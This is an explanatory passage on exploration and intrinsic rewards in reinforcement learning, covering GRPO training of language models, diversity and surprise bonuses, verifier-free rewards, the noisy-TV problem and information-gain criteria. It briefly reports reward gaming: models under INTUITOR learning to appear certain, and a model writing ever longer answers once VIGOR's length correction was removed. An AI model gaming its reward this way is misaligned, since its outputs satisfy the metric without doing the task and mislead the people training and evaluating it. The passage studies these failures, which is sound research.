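Language models face a different form of the problem when researchers train them on the correctness of their answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, one token at a time, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

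advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, just as the agent in the maze learns nothing until it first reaches the exit.

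In this setup, the model doesn't remember earlier attempts at a question, so it can't try an unusual method now and use the result next time. It learns only through changes to its parameters. Whether it discovers a better method depends on how varied its answers are, and training on correctness can reduce that variety.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced part of the loss of exploration to words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". These words are often improbable, but they can start a new line of reasoning. When they appear in wrong answers, GRPO lowers their probability, and over time the model stops using them as rare alternatives. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off and then collapsed as the entropy of the model's choices fell. Adding an entropy bonus hastened the collapse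 because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

Their remedy protects only rare tokens that are still plausible in context, ignoring any token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely one. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, the method protects "wait" at 0.03 but not "cost" at 0.001. A penalty discourages training from eliminating the protected tokens when they appear in answers with a negative advantage. With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17% on five maths benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods, and a larger model trained for 3,000 steps without collapsing. The method gives no reward for novelty, so limiting the damage done by correctness training was enough to maintain exploration.

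Researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is right. In one experiment in *Count Counts*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write database queries. On Spider, whose questions differ from the training data, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 69.0% to 74.7%. But the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%, so the trained model failed more questions in all 16 attempts.

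This loss didn't occur in the same paper's maths experiments, where GRPO raised pass@k from 60.5% to 65.8%, averaged over six benchmarks. Training for correctness can therefore make a model's answers less varied and still allow it to solve more problems.

### Paying language models for surprise, rarity and variety

Several research groups have added an intrinsic reward to keep the answers varied. *CDE* does this with a capped bonus for surprising answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the bonus is at most a third. A surprising right answer then scores up to 1.33, and a confident one close to 1. A surprising wrong answer can score as high as −0.67, while a confident one scores close to −1. The bonus therefore encourages unusual successes and discourages confident mistakes.

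*CDE* found evidence of this second effect. During ordinary GRPO training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout.

The paper also tests a bonus based on disagreement among several estimators. Each estimator is trained on a different sample of the model's answers and predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar text. Using two estimators gave almost no improvement, and the gains levelled off at around four.

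Counting is harder with text than in a grid, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. *CDE* tried grouping answers by a numerical summary of their content, but most ended up in the same few groups. *Count Counts* uses coin flips instead. Each time a piece of text appears, the program flips 20 coins, scoring heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the text. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction for each coin is the average of the flips it has seen for that text. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. Over more visits, heads and tails increasingly cancel out, and the mean of the squared averages falls to about 1/N after N visits, or about 0.01 after 100. Similar texts lead to similar predictions, so the network can also estimate how familiar a new text is.

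The bonus also has to add up correctly over a long answer. Many methods add the standard deviations of the steps, but *Count Counts* adds their variances and then takes the square root. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the result is 10 instead of 100. The method also ignores isolated surprising tokens and, in maths problems, any program code, because the model might otherwise earn the bonus by producing strange text.

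In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group, but only if it is correct. One version of the bonus measures how little the answer's wording overlaps with the others. The other measures the share of its formulas that appear in none of the other answers, so an answer with two unique formulas out of five scores 0.4.

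These are the average scores on maths benchmarks when the models trained with and without the bonuses:

| Bonus | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Disagreement, 16 estimators | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Rarity, added to GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| Rarity, added to DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Diversity, both measures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.7 | 43.1 |

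The gains are consistent but small, between 1.7 and 2.7 points, and the main comparisons don't report how much scores vary between training runs. Some larger gains involve few questions. With 256 attempts per problem, the rarity bonus raised GRPO's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 50% to 60%, which is three more of its 30 problems. Changing the basic algorithm can help as much as adding a bonus. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, averaged 42.2 without a bonus, the same as GRPO with the rarity bonus.

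The bonus also recovered only part of the lost variety. On Spider, it raised the share of questions solved in 16 attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%, still far below the model's 94.6% before training.

### Keeping the bonus tied to correct answers

In these experiments, the bonus depended heavily on the correctness reward. When Hu and colleagues ran controls that rewarded diversity in wrong answers as well as right ones, the model wrote longer and longer answers and its accuracy fell badly. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

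Hu and colleagues describe their bonus as potential-based shaping, but they don't set the potential to zero at the end of the answer. The other terms cancel, leaving the diversity of the finished answer, so training maximises an ordinary weighted sum of task reward and diversity, with the bonus given only for correct answers. Suppose one method is right 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while another is right 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.2 whenever it is right. The first earns 0.9 on average and the second 0.96, so the model would learn to prefer the less accurate method. Hu and colleagues limit this effect by capping the bonus and reducing its weight during training.

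In *CDE*, the surprise bonus helped only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight steadily gave 48.7. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training, then cut it abruptly, and gave 50.6. An abrupt cut may work here because the model already knows a great deal before this training, and the bonus only has to keep it from narrowing its answers too soon. Forbes and colleagues' agent in Montezuma's Revenge had no such knowledge at the start, and its score fell as its bonus disappeared.

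Some evidence suggests that diversity itself is useful. Before adding any bonus, Hu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, one on the more diverse answers and the other on the less diverse ones. The model trained on more diverse answers scored 1.8 points higher on maths benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. In the main experiments, their bonus also helped more outside maths, where it raised the average score from 55.2 to 58.8.

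Nobody has yet established which kind of intrinsic reward is best. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed reinforcement learning for language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found no study that compares the main intrinsic rewards on the same benchmark. They warn that a model can earn a surprise bonus by writing incoherently, and that many differently worded answers may use the same strategy. They suggest training separate policies to explore and to exploit.

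### Training on intrinsic reward alone

Some researchers have removed the correctness reward. Their intrinsic rewards usually favour confidence, which is almost the opposite of curiosity. INTUITOR, for example, rewards a model for being certain of its own answers. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related method called VIGOR, which calculates the gradient that would make each answer more probable and gives the highest reward to the answer with the smallest gradient. The gradient tends to be smaller when the answer already fits the model well.

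They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on maths questions with each kind of reward. The figures are average scores in maths and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge:

| Reward | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.3 | 42.6 | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| Correct answers | 59.2 | 67.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Confidence (INTUITOR) | 57.1 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 43.0 |
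| Small gradients (VIGOR) | 59.1 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |

In maths, VIGOR matched the correctness reward with the smaller model and beat it with the larger one. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Before training, the larger model solved only 43% of a set of school-level problems, while the smaller one solved 68%. These scores are unlikely to reflect how well the models could reason.

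VIGOR works because answers that fit the model well are more often right. Early in training, when Wen and colleagues ranked eight answers to each question by their reward, the top-ranked answers were right 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked ones 52.7%. Ten steps later, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the reward was still useful for identifying right answers, but less informative than before.

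During a longer run with INTUITOR, answers grew longer and accuracy eventually declined. The answers that earned the most reward also became less likely to be right, which suggests that the model was learning to appear certain.

VIGOR itself failed with the smaller model when Wen and colleagues removed its correction for length. Averaging over more tokens makes the gradient smaller, so answers of about 1,000 tokens had gradients half as large as those of about 250 tokens, whatever their quality. Without the correction, the smaller model learned to write ever longer answers. Its score fell to 0.08% on the school-level problems and to zero on two programming benchmarks. The larger model lost only 1.5 points in maths.

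*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing a theoretical limit on models that reward themselves. Such a model can only make better use of what it already knows. Its performance can't exceed its pass@k before training, because the reward provides no new information about which answers are right. A correctness reward provides that information whenever the model happens to produce a right answer.

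Kwiatkowski and colleagues dealt with rare success differently, by making the task reward more informative. They reward a line of reasoning by the logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to a reference answer. Suppose this probability is one in a million after one line of reasoning and one in ten thousand after another. The model would almost certainly answer wrongly in both cases, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would not distinguish them. The logarithmic reward is 4.6 higher for the second, so the model can learn from the difference before it has ever answered correctly.

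On maths questions with short answers, this method did about as well as the ordinary correctness reward, or better. On tasks with long answers, it matched training the model directly on the reference answers, while the correctness reward failed because the model almost never reproduced a long answer exactly. But on these long-answer tasks the model stopped writing out much reasoning, so it was learning mainly from the reference answers. The method makes exploration easier only when someone already knows the answer.

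## Does maximising an intrinsic reward produce useful knowledge?

Every method of combining curiosity with task reward, from a hand-set weight λ to a single Bellman equation, assumes that the intrinsic reward measures something useful. Designers usually hope that it measures learning, but an agent can collect a large intrinsic reward while learning nothing, or less than it could have.

### The noisy television

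Suppose a maze contains a television, and the agent has a button that switches it to a random channel. An agent rewarded for prediction error may press the button forever, because it can't reliably predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. Learning more doesn't solve it, because with ten equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each picture a probability of 0.1, so every press has a surprise of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

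In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television with unpredictable images in a nine-room maze that had a task reward only in the last room. The television drastically slowed learning, although after long training the agents sometimes reached the goal consistently. The researchers point out that the same problem can arise without randomness, because events also stay unpredictable if the agent's model is too simple or the agent can't see everything that matters.

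ICM, which measures prediction error in learned features, ignores noise unrelated to the agent's actions. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that ICM fails when the agent has a "remote control" for a noisy television, because the noise then depends on the agent's actions.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, added noise of this kind to three small grid worlds. Success rates fell to almost zero for agents using random network distillation, ICM, a reward for state entropy or a reward for novelty within an episode. Without the noise, the state-entropy agent had completed one of these tasks about twice as often as the agent using the paper's own reward. Only rewards for disagreement among several models kept working. After seeing enough random pictures, the models all predict the same average picture, so they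 agree even though each is wrong. The paper's own reward also uses disagreement, but subtracts what the earlier steps of an imagined plan would already have taught the agent. It beat plain disagreement in all three noisy tasks.

The models need time to reach this agreement, and until then noise can still attract the agent. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, gave the car in Mountain Car an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. They measured how much of the state space each agent covered:

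| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 91% | 13% |

The study introduces its own learning-progress reward, which descends from Schmidhuber's 1991 design. The reward equals the logarithm of the previous model's expected error minus the logarithm of the current error. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the agent receives ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the error stays at 0.4 because the observation is random, the agent receives nothing. Noise reduced this agent's coverage the least, but without noise, four of the six other methods in the full comparison covered more.

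Common measures of exploration, such as state coverage, can hide an agent's distraction. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television reduced task success by about 11% for an agent with random network distillation and 8% for an agent trained to reach goals. Although these reductions were similar, the first agent spent two to four times as long in the television's room as the second, and it covered 91% of the states, compared with 36%. The noise had added states to the grid, so the high coverage was partly a sign of distraction.

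### Surprise and information

Information gain should avoid the television, because it depends on what the agent believes about its environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference using the probability that a Bayesian agent gives to its next observation *e*:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's confidence that it is in environment ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that environment. An observation can be improbable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment is random. A reward for surprise, −log ξ(e), doesn't distinguish between the two.

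Suppose the agent can toss a coin it knows to be fair, or open an envelope that contains either "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Both initially have a surprise of 1 bit. Every coin toss is equally surprising but provides no information about the environment, while the envelope provides 1 bit of information once. Orseau et al. showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that an agent that maximises information gain doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

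### Comparing two explorers

To find out whether a reward leads to good exploration, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose one in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, based on the record of actions and observations that each policy produces. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use A's record to generate records that have the same probabilities as B's in every possible world, without knowing which world is the real one. A explores strictly better if it is also impossible to generate A's records from B's in this way.

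The forger may use chance, and A may spend longer collecting data than B did. The error of the best forgery is

δ = min_G max_Q ½ Σ_z | P_G(z|Q) − T(z|Q) |

Here G is a method of forging, Q is a possible world and *z* is a possible logbook. T(z|Q) is the probability that B would produce *z* in world Q, and P_G(z|Q) is the probability that a forger using G would. A explores at least as well as B if, for any length of B's logbook, this error approaches zero as A collects more data.

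This error also limits how much the missing evidence can affect a single later decision. If the decision's payoffs are between 0 and 1, using the forged logbook instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ.

### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues then describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2, and gives the successive delays probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its first action permanently puts the machine in one of two modes:

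- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display switched off.
- Play keeps the display on. The agent's buttons control the digit it shows, and the digit's colour is random.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works. An inspecting agent's logbook is therefore enough to simulate a playing agent's, by copying the alarm observations and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, the playing agent's logbook looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Simulating the inspecting agent's logbook would require guessing what inspection would have shown, so the error is 1/2.

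Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, but three common kinds of intrinsic reward favour play.

With a visit-count reward, an agent gets more reward if it sees every possible observation often. An agent that inspects sees a blank display and a silent alarm almost every time, so its bonus for seeing them shrinks. Over 100 steps, it can collect at most about 20.6 in bonuses, while an agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button collects about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over 64 or more steps skips inspection.

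At the first step, a reward for surprise is the same for the inspection result and the random display, since each provides 2 bits. After that, the random colour provides 1 bit each time the display changes, while a blank display provides none, so the agent chooses play at any discount factor below 1.

Empowerment is 1 bit when the buttons control the digit and zero when the display is off. Display and alarm observations alternate, so play provides an average of half a bit per step.

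The alarm example is a strict test because the forgery has to work in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late. If the alarm had ten chances to ring and stayed silent, the playing agent would put the probability of it ringing later at only about 0.1%, so for most purposes it would know the answer by then. The example shows that these rewards can rank policies wrongly, but a playing agent that has time to wait loses little on average.

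### Variety without evidence

In three other small environments, the loss is permanent even on average. Each environment has an unknown bit that the agent can learn only with its first action. Viteri and colleagues calculated how often the best policy for each objective would learn that bit.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, with equal weights on the entropy of actions and of results, the agent reads the bit with probability 1/3. Reading always leads to one result, while the alternative leads at random to one of two, and the agent takes each of these three paths equally often. If the weight on results were zero, as in most of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, the agent would read the bit half the time.

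An agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits never reads the bit, because in any given world reading always leads to the same state, while the random action spreads the agent's visits over two states.

DIAYN, a method for learning diverse skills, rewards an agent for ending up in states from which its current skill can be identified. Suppose the agent can learn a fact by reading a bit. Only one skill can read it, because two skills that both did so could end up in the same state. If the agent has two skills and uses them equally often, it misses the fact at least half the time, even though the skills are perfectly distinguishable.

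### When information gain succeeds

Information gain does better, though the result depends on how the designer measures and adds up changes in belief. Viteri and colleagues compared four measures. With any discount factor below 1, all four make the agent inspect the alarm. They then tested the measures in an environment with four unknown bits, where the agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

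| Measure of belief change | All four at once | Three in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the old and new probabilities. An agent rewarded for this distance, or for absolute change, chooses to learn less, because several small changes in belief add up to more than one large change. Information gain and expected squared change don't have this problem, because the total for each depends only on the agent's first and last beliefs.

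Even ordinary information gain can fail to favour the better policy. Without discounting, every policy in the alarm environment eventually gains the same 2 bits on average, because an agent that listens for long enough becomes almost certain of the answer. Inspecting therefore scores no higher than listening.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie can't happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Undiscounted information gain then always increases when exploration strictly improves. If the least probable world has probability *a*, a forgery with an average error of ε has an error of at most ε/a in any world. With *a* = 0.01, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any world. In the alarm environment, the probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero, so a forgery with a tiny average error can still have a large error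 in some world. The proof also extends to some infinite sets of worlds.

The theorem doesn't cover most reinforcement learning agents, because they discount future rewards. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between learning one bit now and learning two bits, including that one, after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the second option has a discounted value of only 0.9¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 0.70 bits, so the agent chooses to learn less.

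Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds. They list experiments that an agent could run, measure the error in forging each one, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1. The designer has to choose the weights, and no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy.

### Twenty-two small sets of worlds

The theorems concern perfect optimisation, often over unlimited time. Viteri and colleagues also compared objectives over a few steps, in 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. They calculated each policy from the known probabilities, so no agent learned by trial and error. One objective directly minimised the average forgery error over all 128 deterministic three-step experiments, and another minimised the error in the hardest of them.

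The first test compared three-step policies on the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. The policy that minimised average error did better than the one that maximised squared belief change in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. A third policy minimised the largest error while earning at least as much reward for belief change as the average-error policy. It beat the average-error policy in 15 sets, tied in one and lost in six. In 21 of these 22 comparisons, neither policy's recorded data was enough to simulate the other's exactly, so neither explored better by the original criterion.

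In another test, they chose one three-step policy for each of the six objectives as a reference. They then counted the sets of worlds in which a longer policy could reproduce all six reference logbooks with an error of at most 0.02:

| Objective | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum forgery error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Smallest average forgery error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
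| Squared belief change | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Visit counts | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

At five steps, visit counts were barely better than random actions. Minimising forgery error had a clear advantage at five steps but not at four. Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with a different test, their approach had no wins, five ties and five losses against squared belief change. The study therefore doesn't establish that theirs is the best practical reward.

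### Curiosity, game scores and human play

Intrinsic rewards can still lead to useful behaviour in environments that suit them. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks creates new patterns, and losing returns the agent to a familiar start. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity helps because game designers arrange challenges so that curious players make progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agents did worse than random play.

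Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, looked for such relationships in recorded behaviour. They calculated three intrinsic objectives for up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, using 2.1 billion steps of experience. They also measured how similar each agent's play was to human play. These are the correlations across 26 pairs of agents and games:

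| Objective | With human similarity | With task score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (variety of images seen) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The intrinsic objectives correlated more strongly with human-like play than with task score. However, Matusch and colleagues measured human similarity as the overlap between the images that people and agents saw, after reducing each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels. Input entropy also depends on which of these images the agent saw, so part of its correlation with human similarity may come from the method. They also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

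In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because moving the camera produced many different images. The correlations also come mostly from agents that weren't maximising these quantities. An agent trained to maximise one of them might find a way to raise it that has little to do with human play, as in the noisy-TV problem.

### A flawed term inside one objective

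Combining an intrinsic reward with task reward doesn't correct what the intrinsic reward measures. Suppose an agent in the alarm environment maximises task reward plus β times its one-step empowerment in bits. With γ = 0.9, playing yields about 4.7 more bits of discounted empowerment than inspecting, so the agent will inspect only if knowing the answer raises its task return by more than 4.7β. If it raises the return by 0.4, the agent inspects at β = 0.05 but not at β = 0.1. Leibfried and colleagues proved that a combined objective has a unique solution, but uniqueness would not make either choice correct.

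Information gain, which is part of expected free energy, has the best theoretical support of these rewards, but an agent can earn it for knowledge it can't use, as with the coin under the cup. If the agent's task were to keep a certain digit on the display, the better explorer would fail, because inspection would switch the display off. Viteri and colleagues' criterion ignores what an agent gives up while it collects evidence, including its ability to act afterwards. An agent has reason to want as much evidence as possible when it is preparing for unknown tasks, but may need very little if it has one known task.

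Sometimes no policy can learn everything, and the criterion then doesn't determine what to learn. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can read only one of two unknown bits, and no policy explores strictly better than any other. If both bits are equally uncertain, reading either gives the same information gain. If the agent earns 1 for naming the first bit correctly and 0.1 for naming the second, the task reward favours reading the first.
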